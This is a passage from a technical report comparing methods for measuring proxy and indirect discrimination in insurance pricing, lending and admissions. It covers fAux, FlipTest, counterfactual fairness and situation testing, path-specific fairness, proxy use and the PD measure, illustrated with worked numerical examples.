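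Ideally, the test would multiply the model's response to each covariate by the covariate's response to the protected attribute. The second quantity is usually unknown, so fAux estimates it by running the auxiliary model in reverse. If *f* is the gradient of the model under test and *a* is the gradient of the auxiliary model, the basic score for a single attribute is

(*f* · *a*) ÷ |*a*|².

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and |*a*| is the length of the gradient. The tester flags a person if the absolute value of the score exceeds a chosen threshold.

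Suppose the invented insurer's postcode is a number that varies smoothly from 0 in the North to 1 in the South, and that the insurer also uses annual mileage, which is unrelated to group membership. The price rises by 80 per unit of postcode and 30 per unit of mileage, so *f* is (80, 30). The estimated chance of belonging to B rises by 0.6 per unit of postcode and does not change with mileage, so *a* is (0.6, 0). The score is 48 ÷ 0.36, or about 133. If the price depended on mileage alone, the score would be zero.

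The score is higher than the group gap of 48 because it corresponds to a complete switch in predicted group, from a 0% to a 100% probability of being in B. Moving from North to South only changes that probability from 20% to 80%, so the method extrapolates beyond any real postcode. As a result, weaker proxies can get higher scores. If 65% of each group lived in its own postcode instead of 80%, the proxy part of the gap would fall from 36 to 9, but the fAux score would rise from 133 to 167.

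This also conflicts with the paper's explanation that a person should pass if either gradient is small. The basic score divides by the length of the auxiliary gradient, so it can become very large when that gradient is small. Castiglione and colleagues offer a variant that scales both gradients to a length of one, which avoids this problem but discards the size of the effect. If postcode were the only covariate, Southern surcharges of 1 and 80 would both get the maximum score.

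To test fAux where the right answer was known, the researchers built artificial datasets by joining two real ones. They used the label from one dataset as the outcome and the label from the other as the protected attribute, then matched records so that the two labels were correlated to a chosen degree. They trained the models they tested without the protected attribute, so a test that changed only that attribute would have detected no discrimination. They report that fAux identified discrimination in both artificial and real data.

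The fAux test needs the model's gradients. An outside auditor who can only request quotes could not use it directly, and neither could a company whose model is a set of decision trees, because a tree's output changes in jumps.

### Pairing people across groups

FlipTest, a 2019 method that Castiglione and colleagues used for comparison, matches each person with a counterpart from the other group, whose other features can differ too. It pairs the members of the two groups so that the total difference between partners is as small as possible. To do this, it draws on optimal transport, a branch of mathematics about turning one distribution into another with the least total movement.

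For the invented insurer, the best pairing matches ten Northerners in A with the ten Northerners in B, and the ten Southerners in A with ten Southerners in B. The other 30 members of A, all Northerners, must be paired with the remaining 30 members of B, all Southerners. The unaware price is the same within each of the first 20 pairs and differs by 80 within each of the other 30, so the average difference over all 50 pairs is 48.

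Any one-to-one pairing would give the same average, because the average difference between partners always equals the difference between the group averages. But pairing similar people shows where the gap comes from. Here it comes entirely from pairs whose postcodes differ. An arbitrary pairing could match Northerners in B with Southerners in A and produce large differences in both directions.

The pairing depends on how the tester measures similarity, including whether a ten-year difference in age matters more than a $10,000 difference in income. Exact optimal transport also becomes impractical for large datasets with many features. With 50,000 people in each group, there are 2.5 billion possible pairs to compare. FlipTest therefore approximates it by generating a counterpart for each person with a generative adversarial network, a type of neural network trained to produce realistic data.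 Castiglione and colleagues warn that such methods can be unstable and can produce unrealistic records.

### When the covariates reflect real risk

The dependence-aware result of 48 for the unaware price includes 12 that comes from a real difference in risk between the postcodes. The discrimination-free price removes the rest but still fails these tests. Its basic fAux score is 33, and 30 of the 50 pairs in the optimal transport example pay different prices.

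If the invented insurer doesn't use group membership to set prices, it would have to charge everyone the same price to get a dependence-aware result of zero. It would also have to do this to meet a rule requiring equal average prices.

Some of the dependence may also have causes other than the protected attribute. In the earlier example, the insurer's male customers were ten years older than its female customers. A dependence-aware test would show a price difference of 10, even though being male did not make anyone older.

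A large result is therefore a reason to investigate a covariate, but it does not show that using the covariate is unjustified. To separate the 12 from the 36, the tester has to find out how much living in the South adds to claims within each group. FlipTest and fAux do not use this information. Two insurers with the same customers and prices would get the same results, even if the Southern surcharge matched the cost of local accidents at one company and was four times that cost at the other.

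## Comparing a person with a causal counterfactual

Clara has published 12 papers and applies for tenure at a university that considers only the number of publications. The university turns her down, and she claims sex discrimination. Álvarez and Ruggieri (2024), in *Mutatis Mutandis*, use this invented case to ask whom the university should compare her with. Mike also has 12 papers, and the university refused him too, which suggests it treated Clara fairly. But Clara is a mother, and research on academics has found that parenthood holds back women's careers more than men's. If motherhood reduced her output by about six papers, a better match may be Vincent, who has 18 papers and recently got tenure.

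Lawyers call the other person in such a comparison the comparator. Mike is an all-else-equal comparator (*ceteris paribus* in the paper), someone from the other group whose covariates are as close as possible to Clara's. Vincent is an adjusted comparator (*mutatis mutandis*), someone whose covariates are close to those Clara would have had as a man. In symbols, let *x* be the complainant's covariates, *x̃* the covariates she would have had in the other group, and *x′* those of the comparator. If *d* measures how different two people are and ε is a small number, the two definitions are

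all else equal: *d*(*x*, *x′*) ≤ ε
adjusted: *d*(*x̃*, *x′*) ≤ ε.

If the protected attribute has no effect on the covariates, *x̃* equals *x* and the definitions coincide.

The isolated perturbation test uses an all-else-equal comparator, which differs from Clara only in the protected feature. Dependence-aware tests also change the covariates, but only by amounts that match the differences between groups. The adjusted comparator requires a claim about what would have happened to Clara herself if her protected feature had been different, which is stronger than a claim about group differences.

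Comparing Clara with Mike is appropriate if she suspects that the committee would have promoted a man with her record, and Álvarez and Ruggieri do not argue against it. If her complaint is that counting papers puts mothers at a disadvantage, the relevant comparison is with Vincent.

### Structural causal models

Nobody can observe *x̃*, so researchers calculate it with a structural causal model. The model has one equation for each variable, showing how it depends on its causes and on a background term that covers everything else about the person. A causal graph shows the same structure with arrows from causes to effects.

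Álvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, simulate a bank whose female applicants have lower salaries and smaller account balances because of their sex. The size of the penalty varies at random between women, but the arithmetic is easier with the average penalties:

salary = *U*₁ − 15,000 × *W*
balance = 0.3 × salary − 1,200 × *W* + *U*₂

*W* is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and *U*₁ and *U*₂ are the background terms. The bank approves a loan if salary plus five times the balance exceeds 225,000. It doesn't use the applicant's sex.

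Suppose a woman earns 90,000 and has 25,000 in her account. Her score is 215,000, so the bank rejects her. Working out what would have happened if she had been a man takes three steps:

1. **Abduction** infers her background terms from what we know about her. Her salary implies that *U*₁ is 105,000, and her balance then implies that *U*₂ is −800.
2. **Action** changes *W* from 1 to 0 and leaves the background terms alone.
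3. **Prediction** runs the equations again. Her salary becomes 105,000 and her balance 0.3 × 105,000 − 800 = 30,700.

Her new score is 258,500, and the bank approves the loan. Her balance rises by 5,700, of which 1,200 is the direct effect of sex and 4,500 comes from the higher salary.

The background terms make this a calculation about her rather than an average man. Her *U*₂ of −800 means she has slightly less in the bank than is typical for a woman on her salary, and the model assumes that if she were a man, she would be equally far below the typical man.

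### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, turned this calculation into a definition. A model is counterfactually fair if its prediction for a person has the same distribution in the real world and in a world where that person belonged to another group:

P(*Ŷ*(*a*) = *y* | *x*, *a*) = P(*Ŷ*(*a′*) = *y* | *x*, *a*).

Here *Ŷ*(*a′*) is the prediction after the three steps have changed the attribute from *a* to *a′*. The person's real covariates *x* and group *a* appear on both sides because the background terms are inferred from them.

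In one of the paper's examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and also prefer red cars. Members of one race like red cars more than other people do, but they are no more aggressive and have no more accidents. An insurer that charges extra for red cars will therefore overcharge members of that race.

Suppose that each car's redness score equals its driver's aggressiveness, plus 1 if the driver belongs to group B, and that a driver's expected number of accidents equals their aggressiveness. An insurer that knows the driver's group can recover aggressiveness exactly by subtracting 1 from the redness score for members of B.

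| Price | Change if only the group switches from A to B | Change if the car's colour follows |
|---|---|---|
| Redness, minus 1 for members of B | −1 | 0 |
| Redness alone | 0 | 1 |

The two tests give opposite results for each price. The price that uses group membership is counterfactually fair but fails the isolated test, which the price that ignores group membership passes even though it overcharges every member of B.

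The discrimination-free price of Lindholm and colleagues would not help here. With groups of equal size, it would be redness minus 0.5 for everyone, so members of B would still pay 1 more on average despite having no more accidents. That method suits the invented insurer's postcodes, because living in the South itself adds to claims. A red car is only a sign of aggressiveness, not a cause of accidents, and it is a weaker sign in a member of B.

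A simple way to satisfy the definition is to predict only from things that the protected attribute does not affect. Few recorded covariates qualify, so Kusner and colleagues predicted from estimates of the background terms instead. They tried this with data on 21,790 students at US law schools, predicting first-year grades from undergraduate grades and law school admission test scores. They believed that race and sex affected both inputs, so one version of their model replaced each input with a residual, which is how far the student was above or below the level expected for their race and sex. Another version assumed that a hidden quantity, "knowledge", influenced all the grades and scores, and predicted first-year grades from an estimate of it.

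| Model | Typical prediction error |
|---|---|
| All features, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Residuals | 0.918 |
| Estimated knowledge | 0.929 |

The loss of accuracy was small. When the researchers used the "knowledge" model to simulate a change of race, the predictions of the model without race and sex shifted, though less than those of the full model. This result is only as reliable as the "knowledge" model.

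Researchers disagree about how far counterfactual fairness differs from equal average outcomes. Rosenblatt (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, argues that any counterfactually fair algorithm also gives equal average outcomes, and that a trivial change makes any algorithm with equal average outcomes counterfactually fair. *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024) rejects the equivalence. The insurer whose male customers happened to be ten years older is a counterexample to Rosenblatt's first claim. Being male did not make them older, so a price based on age alone is counterfactually fair, yet men pay 10 more on average. The argument works better for an attribute like race at birth, if it causes everything that correlates with it.

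### Counterfactual situation testing

One comparison between a real person and an imaginary one may not persuade a court, which will usually want evidence of a pattern. Álvarez and Ruggieri's 2025 method therefore compares groups of real applicants. For each woman in the bank's records, it does the following:

1. It finds the *k* women whose salary and balance are closest to hers, and calculates the share that the bank rejected.
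2. It works out the salary and balance that she would have had as a man.
3. It finds the *k* men closest to those figures, and calculates the share that the bank rejected.
4. It flags her case if the women's rejection rate is higher than the men's.

Situation testing, an older method, skips the second step and compares her with men whose salaries and balances are close to her actual ones. These men are all-else-equal comparators, whereas the new method uses adjusted comparators.

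Álvarez and Ruggieri ran both methods on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, of whom 1,712 were women, and on the law school data. For the law school data, they invented a rule that admits applicants if 0.6 times their undergraduate grade average plus 0.4 times their test score is above 20.8. The table shows how many people each method flagged.

| Data and attribute | People tested | All else equal, *k* = 15 | Adjusted, *k* = 15 | All else equal, *k* = 250 | Adjusted, *k* = 250 |
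|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, sex | 1,712 | 55 | 288 | 204 | 534 |
| Law school, race | about 3,500 | 33 | 256 | 78 | 503 |
| Law school, gender | about 9,500 | 77 | 78 | 484 | 493 |

With 15 neighbours, the adjusted method flagged all 55 women that the older method had flagged in the loan data, and 233 more. For those 233, the bank had rejected 92% of similar women and 99% of similar men, so the older method detected no disadvantage. But the bank had rejected only 5% of the men who resembled the women's counterfactuals.

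The paper gives the bank's acceptance probability as 13.5% for women and 40% for men, which makes the disparity look larger than it is. Those figures are shares of all 5,000 applicants, so 13.5% of applicants were women who got a loan. An earlier version of the work, Álvarez and Ruggieri (2023), also titled *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, reports that the bank rejected 60.9% of women and 39.2% of men, which means it accepted about 39% of women and 61% of men. If the women had the salaries and balances they would have had as men, the bank would have rejected 38.7% of them, almost the same as the men's rate.

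### Why the older method found anything

The bank's rule doesn't use sex, so a man with the same salary and balance as a woman always gets the same decision. With perfect matching, the all-else-equal method would have flagged nobody. It flagged the 55 cases only because the nearest men differed from the women in salary or balance.

In this simulation, every man's salary is a multiple of $10,000, while women's salaries fall between those multiples. For the 55 flagged cases, the similar women had an average salary of $94,372 and an average balance of $26,093, for a score of about 224,800. The "similar" men averaged $96,182 and $26,347, for a score of about 227,900. The bank's cut-off is 225,000, so this small mismatch put most of the men above it.

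Using more neighbours (a larger *k*) makes the matches worse because the method has to include people who are less alike. This helps explain why the number of all-else-equal cases rose from 55 to 204. If *k* were as large as the whole dataset, either method would compare the rejection rates of all women and all men.

The same applies to the law school results, since the admissions rule ignores race and gender. Another weakness is that the matching there gives scaled grades and test scores equal weight, although the rule depends mostly on test scores. Two applicants can therefore count as close and still get different decisions.

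### Why race mattered more than gender

The adjusted method flagged many more people than the older one for race but not for gender, because the fitted causal model makes much larger adjustments for race than for gender. *Mutatis Mutandis* estimates that being non-white lowers an applicant's undergraduate grade average by 0.22 and their test score by 4.64. Under the admissions rule, this lowers the applicant's score by 0.6 × 0.22 + 0.4 × 4.64, or about 2 points. Being a woman raises the grade average by 0.13 and lowers the test score by 0.61, a net drop of about 0.17 points under the same rule.

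A non-white applicant who is 2 points below the cut-off can therefore have a counterfactual that clears it, while a woman has to be within 0.17 points. The men near a woman's counterfactual are mostly the same men who are near the woman herself, so the two methods nearly agree for gender. Many of the 78 gender cases probably also come from imperfect matching, since a direct check of whether each woman's own decision would change found only 56.

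### What the flags mean

Álvarez and Ruggieri also compare their method with counterfactual fairness, which checks only whether the decision about the complainant would change. In the loan data, the decision would have changed from rejection to approval for 376 women. When they added each woman and her counterfactual to the two groups of 15, their method flagged all 376 and another 44. They present such extra cases as discrimination by a counterfactually fair model.

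However, the bank had approved all 44 of these women. The men's groups in these cases contained no rejections, so the women's counterfactuals must have been approved too. The method flagged the women because the bank had rejected some of the women around them. That may be useful evidence about how the bank treats women near the cut-off, but it is odd to call someone who got the loan a victim of individual discrimination.

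The confidence interval that the method gives for each case can create a false sense of precision. For one complainant, the bank had rejected everyone in the women's group and nobody in the men's, so the 95% interval for the difference ran from 1.00 to 1.00. The formula gives an interval of zero width whenever the two rejection rates are 0 and 1, however few people are in the groups. The interval also doesn't account for uncertainty about the causal model that produced the counterfactual.

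Another experiment looked at non-white women, who may face discrimination that neither race nor gender explains on its own. With 15 neighbours, the adjusted method flagged 8 non-white women on both race and gender when it tested the attributes separately, and 130 when it treated "non-white woman" as a single attribute. Álvarez and Ruggieri take this as support for legal scholars who want the law to recognise intersectional discrimination. But race accounts for most of the difference. Among the cases that only the combined test found, the average rejection rates in the race test were 93% for the complainants' group and 23% for the comparators', compared with 96% and 94% in the gender test. Many of these women would have had a claim based on race alone, and were not flagged on both attributes only because gender made so little difference.

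Álvarez and Ruggieri acknowledge that testing for indirect discrimination in a setting already known to be biased can sound like "a self-fulfilling prophecy". They describe a flag as initial evidence, which the bank can answer by justifying its use of salary and balance. The method cannot show whether the bank gives these covariates more weight than is justified.

### Which causal paths count as unfair

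Counterfactual fairness rules out every effect of the protected attribute on a decision, including effects that many people would accept. Path-specific fairness allows the attribute to influence the decision along some causal paths but not others.

Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, explain this with an example from college admissions. Race affects educational opportunities, which affect test scores in two ways. Better opportunities improve a student's academic preparation, which raises the score, and they also raise it directly, for example through access to test coaching. A college might accept the effect of preparation but object to the effect of coaching.

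To calculate the effect of one path, we change race along that path and keep its original value along all the others. Suppose opportunity is 10 in the first group and 8 in the second, preparation is five times opportunity, and the test score is preparation plus twice opportunity. An applicant from the second group then has preparation of 40 and a score of 40 + 16 = 56.

| Paths along which race changes | Preparation | Coaching | Score |
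|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 16 | 56 |
| Coaching only | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Preparation only | 50 | 16 | 66 |
| Both | 50 | 20 | 70 |

A college that objects only to coaching would compare this applicant with someone who scored 60. Full counterfactual fairness would require comparing the applicant with someone who scored 70.

Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, sort the paths more simply, by labelling variables. They call a variable "resolving" if the attribute influences it in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. Their example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate than men because they applied to more competitive departments. Within departments, women did slightly better. If we accept choice of department as a resolving variable, the lower overall rate is no longer evidence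 of discrimination.

Kilbertus and colleagues use "proxy" more narrowly than this report does, to mean a variable that the attribute affects and that should not influence the decision, such as a name or the language someone speaks at home. A sceptic treats every path from the attribute to the decision as suspect unless it passes through a resolving variable, while someone with what they call the "benevolent viewpoint" accepts every path unless it passes through a proxy.

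One advantage of focusing on proxies is that changing a person's name is easier to imagine than changing their race. On this definition, a model has no proxy discrimination if setting the proxy to a different value leaves the distribution of its predictions unchanged. Suppose that having a foreign-sounding name has lowered people's past pay by 5,000 a year, and a lender's model uses past pay. Deleting names from the data would leave that penalty in place. To remove it, the lender has to add 5,000 back to the past pay of applicants with such names, so the model needs the name as an input. The lender also cannot estimate the 5,000 by simply comparing average pay, because people with foreign-sounding names may earn less for other reasons connected with their ethnicity.

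For the invented insurer, these labels are too coarse. If postcode is a resolving variable, the whole gap of 48 under the unaware price is acceptable. If it is a proxy in Kilbertus and colleagues' sense, the insurer may not charge Southerners anything extra, even the 20 that living in the South adds to claims. Path-specific effects do not help either, because the unaware price has only one path, from group to postcode to price. To separate the 36 from the 12, we need to know why the insurer's surcharge is 80 instead of 20, which depends on how it set its prices, not on how its customers came to live where they do.

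### Can anyone switch a person's race?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to the idea of two people who are identical except for race. Race is a social category that has shaped people's schooling, neighbourhoods and work, so the same record means something different for a Black applicant than for a white one. Kohler-Hausmann writes, in a passage quoted by Álvarez and Ruggieri, that treating discrimination as the effect of race "misrepresents what race is and how it produces effects in the world". Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu later extended the argument to sex.

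Álvarez and Ruggieri accept this as a criticism of the all-else-equal comparator and respond with the adjusted one, which lets the rest of a person's record change. They also recognise that Kohler-Hausmann largely opposes using causal models to test for discrimination at all. The adjusted comparator allows more to change, but it still requires something to stay the same. Abduction treats the background terms as a part of the person that race has not affected. If race has shaped a person's ambitions, friendships and sense of what is possible, it is hard to say what that part contains. Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, make the related point that anyone using the definition must first choose which imaginary worlds to consider and what makes one close to ours.

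Kusner and colleagues reply that it is counterproductive to deny that race and sex can be causes. They treat "changing someone's race" as shorthand for a set of more specific changes, each of which may be possible even if nobody could make them all at once. For example, experimenters have sent employers CVs that differ only in the name, which changes the race that the employer perceives.

This reply works well for an employer who reacts to a name. It helps less with a model that never sees race and relies on income, postcode and credit history. There is no perception of race to change in that case, and the counterfactual would have to alter decades of the applicant's life. For many purposes, it may be enough to ask how an applicant's record would differ without a particular disadvantage, such as the effect of motherhood on Clara's publications. That doesn't require knowing who Clara would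 have been as a man.

### Can anyone know the causal model?

People who accept the idea of switching a person's race or sex can still disagree about the equations in the causal model. Kusner and colleagues concede that the assumptions behind counterfactuals are generally impossible to test, even with experiments on every variable, because infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data.

The invented insurer shows how this affects individuals. In group A, 40 members live in the North and 10 in the South. If they had belonged to group B, 40 of the 50 would have lived in the South. Here are two models that fit this equally well:

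| Model | Northerners in A who would have lived in the South | Southerners in A who would have lived in the North |
|---|---|---|
| Each person has a fixed leaning towards the South, and being in B lowers the threshold for living there | 30 of 40 | 0 of 10 |
| A person's postcode in one group says nothing about their postcode in the other | 32 of 40 | 2 of 10 |

Under the unaware price, both models imply that members of A would have paid 48 more on average as members of B. Only one implies that some Southerners in A would have paid less. No data could show which model is right about this, because no customer can be observed as a member of both groups. The average effect is therefore better supported than any one customer's counterfactual, which is a problem for a method meant to assess individual complaints.

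The average can also be wrong if the model leaves out a common cause or includes an arrow where no effect exists. In the earlier example, an analyst who assumed that sex affected age would give a 35-year-old woman a 45-year-old male counterfactual, even though the ages differed only because of who happened to buy the insurance. Álvarez and Ruggieri assume there are no hidden common causes, which they admit is hard to test.

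More data of the same kind may not help. The computer scientists Moritz Hardt, Eric Price and Nati Srebro constructed two scenarios that produce identical records, and Kilbertus and colleagues examine the causes in each. In the first, the protected attribute affects the outcome only through a resolving variable. In the second, the attribute affects the outcome directly, and the supposedly resolving variable combines the attribute with a consequence of the outcome. The most accurate model makes the same predictions in both but discriminates only in the second. Kilbertus and colleagues use the pair to prove that no fairness test based on the records alone can generally tell such cases apart.

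Researchers have suggested two ways to handle uncertainty about the causal model. Kusner and colleagues recommend making a predictive model approximately fair under several competing causal models at once. Álvarez and Ruggieri suggest that the people involved agree on a causal model, and they treat whether it is the true one as secondary. A bank and its regulator may be able to agree when they design a lending system together, but agreement is much less likely in a lawsuit, where the choice of causal model could decide who wins.

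### When enforcing the definition does harm

Nilforoshan and colleagues raise a different problem, which would remain even if everyone knew the true causal model. They simulated 100,000 college applicants. One group had fewer educational opportunities and therefore lower average preparation and test scores. They then looked for the best admissions policy that satisfied each of several causal definitions of fairness. In every case, some other policy would have admitted more students from the disadvantaged group and produced more graduates.

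The only policy that satisfied either counterfactual fairness or path-specific fairness was a lottery that gave every applicant the same chance, whatever their score.

To see why, take the applicant with the highest chance of admission. Fairness requires that this chance stay the same if the applicant's race changes. In the simulation, changing race could lead to any test score, so the new chance is an average over everyone in the other group. That average can equal the highest chance only if everyone in the other group has that chance. The same argument, starting from someone in the other group, shows that everyone in the applicant's own group must have it too. If the college also considered age, and race had no effect on age, the college could admit people by age but still not by test score.

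The argument fails if race changes every applicant's score by the same amount. If it always lowers the score by 14 points, the college can set cut-offs of 70 for one group and 56 for the other, and each applicant will get the same decision in both worlds. Nilforoshan and colleagues think such uniform effects are rare in practice, but many practical methods assume nearly uniform effects, including the law school model that subtracts a fixed number of points from every non-white applicant's test score.

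Nilforoshan and colleagues also prove that if decision-makers value academic success and are neutral or favourable towards diversity, causal definitions of this kind almost always lead to policies that are worse on both counts. But the better policies use a separate cut-off for each group, which the law may forbid. The result also concerns decisions made to satisfy a definition. An auditor can still use a counterfactual comparison to find out how much a disadvantage contributed to a rejection, without settling whether the remedy is a new admissions rule, separate cut-offs or better schools.

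## Measuring proxy discrimination from prices and decisions

Counterfactual comparisons depend on a theory of how race or sex affects the rest of a person's life. An auditor can avoid relying on such a theory by leaving each customer's data unchanged and looking for signs that a covariate is acting as a proxy for the protected attribute, whether in the model's internal calculations, its prices or its decisions. The auditor still has to know or estimate which group people belong to.

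### Proxies inside a model

In *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) look inside the model for what they call proxy use. This occurs when one of the model's intermediate calculations is closely associated with the protected attribute and also influences the output. In a decision tree, for example, such a calculation might be the condition "lives in one of these two zip codes".

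One of their examples is a bank that serves two mostly white zip codes and two mostly Black ones. If it lends only in the white zip codes, comparing approval rates will reveal the difference. To hide the pattern, the bank also offers loans to people who have shown little interest in one and would probably decline. Suppose that half of each group is keen to borrow, and that the bank approves only the keen applicants from the white zip codes and only the uninterested ones from the Black zip codes. It then approves half of each group, so the group gap is zero even though the bank refuses every keen applicant from the Black zip codes. The isolated test also gives zero, because the model doesn't use race.

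Two numbers reveal the problem. Let *U* be the result of the intermediate calculation and *Z* the protected attribute. Their association is

1 − [*H*(*U* | *Z*) + *H*(*Z* | *U*)] ÷ *H*(*U*, *Z*),

where *H* measures uncertainty in bits. The score is 0 if *U* and *Z* are independent and 1 if each reveals the other completely. The influence of *U* is the chance that a person's decision changes when the result of their own calculation is replaced with that of a randomly chosen person. For the bank's condition "lives in a mostly Black zip code", the association is close to 1. If the groups are equal in size, the influence is about 0.5, because half of all random replacements come from the other kind of zip code and each of those reverses the decision.

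A proxy must predict the protected attribute and also be predictable from it, because a model's inputs, if there are enough of them, can nearly always predict the protected attribute together. A bank might lend in one white and one Black zip code, chosen because both are suburban. Zip code still predicts race, but the condition the bank uses does not, so Datta and colleagues don't count this as proxy use.

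Their program checks every intermediate calculation in a model and lists those that exceed chosen thresholds for both numbers. A person then decides which uses are acceptable. If a use is unacceptable, the program replaces part of the model with a constant, choosing the replacement that reduces accuracy the least.

Datta and colleagues tried this on a decision tree trained on the Adult data without gender. The tree's first condition concerned relationship status, which was strongly associated with gender and had a large influence on the output. The program repaired the tree by removing a later condition about education. It kept the first condition, whose influence then fell below the threshold. In a tree trained on 125 Japanese credit applications, the first condition was whether the applicant was jobless. Its association with gender was only 0.020, but this was still four times the association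 between the final decisions and gender. A lender could argue that it needs to know whether an applicant has a job.

The method needs access to the model's code, and its results depend on how that code is written. Datta and colleagues proved that no definition based purely on inputs and outputs can meet four conditions they consider reasonable. One is that a strong predictor of race should count the same whether the model calculates it or receives it as an input. Another is that a model whose inputs are all independent of race should never count as using a proxy. They therefore chose a definition that depends on the program's structure, so two programs that make identical decisions can get different results. A developer could hide a proxy by rewriting the program. The method can also miss many weak proxies that are influential only in combination.

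Proxy use is also a poor measure of how much of a covariate's influence is justified. For the invented insurer's postcode-only price, the association between postcode and group is 0.16 and the influence of postcode is 0.5. The discrimination-free price has the same two values, because a price change of 20 counts as much as a change of 80.

### Distance from an acceptable price

Lindholm and colleagues do take the size of the price difference into account, and their measure works on any price list without access to the model behind it. They start by defining a set of prices that contain no proxy discrimination:

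*c* + the sum over all groups *d* of *v*(*d*) × μ(*x*, *d*).

As before, μ(*x*, *d*) is the expected claims of customers with covariates *x* in group *d*. The constant *c* and the weights *v*(*d*) must be the same for every customer. The weights can't be negative, and their sum can't exceed 1. The discrimination-free price belongs to this set, with *c* equal to zero and each weight equal to the group's share of customers. A flat price also belongs, because it doesn't distinguish between customers, and so does any mixture of the two.

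The proxy discrimination measure, PD, finds the price in this set that is closest to the actual price π(*x*) and calculates how much of the variation in actual prices it leaves unexplained:

PD = the smallest possible average of [π(*x*) − *c* − the sum of *v*(*d*) × μ(*x*, *d*)]² ÷ the variance of π(*x*).

For the invented insurer, living in the South adds 20 to expected claims in either group. Since the weights add up to at most 1, no price in the set can be more than 20 higher for Southerners than for Northerners. So the closest match to the unaware prices of 120 and 200 is 150 and 170, each 30 off. The unaware prices are each 40 away from their average of 160, so PD is 30² ÷ 40², or about 0.56, which means that just over half of the variation in price is proxy discrimination on this measure.

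PD is zero exactly when a price belongs to the set, and 1 when the price is unrelated to expected claims in any group.

Lindholm and colleagues applied the measure to data from a large motor insurer that had recorded customers' ethnicity but had not used it to set prices. The data covered 165,511 policy-years and 41,608 claims from around the turn of the century. The researchers numbered the five ethnic groups instead of naming them, to protect the insurer's identity. Group 1 had about 36 claims per 100 policy-years, compared with 23 to 26 for the other groups. The researchers calculated PD for predicted claim frequencies, which they used in place of prices.

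| Predictions | PD | Share of variance between ethnic groups |
|---|---|---|
| Use ethnicity | 0.0092 | 0.089 |
| Leave ethnicity out | 0.0028 | 0.064 |
| Discrimination-free | 0 | 0.053 |

A PD of 0.0028 means that proxy discrimination accounted for under 0.3% of the variation in predictions. The share is small mainly because factors such as age and type of vehicle affect claims much more. But the effect was concentrated among young drivers in group 1. The researchers found this by also calculating, for each customer, the difference between the actual prediction and the closest acceptable one. For some members of group 1, this difference reached about 0.06 claims a year, compared with an average of 0.25 claims a year per customer.

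They then used Shapley values to divide PD among the covariates. The largest contributor was an unnamed covariate with five possible values. One of these values applied to 17% of group 1 but to under 2% of every other group, so it was rare overall but strong evidence of membership in group 1.

### Two problems with the measure

Prices and expected claims have to be on the same scale. If the invented insurer added a 30% profit margin to its discrimination-free prices, they would become 195 and 221. The difference would be 26, more than the 20 allowed, and PD would rise from zero to about 0.05, even though the margin doesn't depend on anyone's group. Lindholm and colleagues state that multiplying every price by the same positive number leaves PD unchanged. That cannot be true when the weights have an upper limit, and one of the paper's examples contradicts it. An auditor should therefore remove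 any proportional margin before calculating PD.

PD can also be zero when a proxy effect hides part of a covariate's real effect. Suppose that 55% of group B lived in the North and 55% of group A in the South. Living in the South would be weak evidence of belonging to A, and the unaware prices would be 155 in the North and 165 in the South. Southerners would pay only 10 more, although living there adds 20 to their claims. Yet these prices are halfway between the discrimination-free prices and a flat price of 160, so they belong to the acceptable set and PD is zero. Lindholm and colleagues say that the definition could be made stricter for unaware prices by setting *c* to zero and requiring the weights to add to 1.

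Abootalebi, Tsanakas and Zhu (2026), in *Differential Measurement of Proxy Discrimination*, handle this case better by separating a covariate's two effects. They use one copy of the covariates, *x*, to look up expected claims and a second copy, *x′*, to estimate group membership:

ν(*x*, *x′*) = the sum over all groups *d* of μ(*x*, *d*) × P(*d* | *x′*).

When the copies are the same, this is the unaware price, which is 120 for a Northerner in the original example. Changing only *x* to the South gives 120 × 0.8 + 220 × 0.2 = 140, so the direct effect of postcode is 20. Changing only *x′* gives 100 × 0.2 + 200 × 0.8 = 180, so the proxy effect is 60. With the 55% split, the direct effect is still 20 and the proxy effect is −10.

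For a numerical covariate such as age, Abootalebi and colleagues use rates of change. With two groups, the proxy effect of covariate *i* is

(the rate at which the chance of belonging to group 1 changes with *i*) × [μ(*x*, 1) − μ(*x*, 0)].

Proxy discrimination is zero if the covariate carries no information about the group, or if the two groups have the same expected claims. In one motor insurance dataset, the estimated odds that a policyholder was a woman fell by about 1% with each year of age, so age was a weak proxy for sex. The researchers found weak but detectable proxy effects related to gender across two datasets, and noted that an insurer may find it useful to show a regulator that such effects are small.

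Unlike PD, this method analyses the best prediction an insurer could make without the protected attribute. An insurer whose actual prices differ from that prediction would need PD or a similar measure to assess them.

### Why equal averages are a different aim

Under the discrimination-free price, PD is zero, but the group gap of 12 remains because more members of B live in the South.

| Price | North | South | PD | Group gap | Share of variance between groups |
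|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode only | 120 | 200 | 0.56 | 48 | 0.36 |
| Discrimination-free | 150 | 170 | 0 | 12 | 0.36 |
| Flat | 160 | 160 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The flat price closes the gap but makes Northerners subsidise Southerners in both groups. If the insurer can use group membership, it could instead add 6 to the discrimination-free price for every member of A and subtract 6 for every member of B. Both groups would pay 160 on average, and Southerners would still pay 20 more than Northerners of the same group. But a member of A would pay 12 more than a member of B in the same postcode, which is direct discrimination.

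The share in the table's last column is a common measure of inequality between groups, but it can be misleading by itself. It doesn't change when the insurer stops using postcode as a proxy, because the spread of all prices shrinks by the same proportion as the gap. An auditor who reported only this share would miss the gap's fall from 48 to 12, so it is worth reporting the gap in money too.

### Regulators' regression tests

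Regulators have proposed a simpler check based on omitted-variable bias. The auditor fits one regression without the protected attribute and another with it, then compares a covariate's coefficient in the two. If the coefficient differs, its value in the first regression may include some of the attribute's effect.

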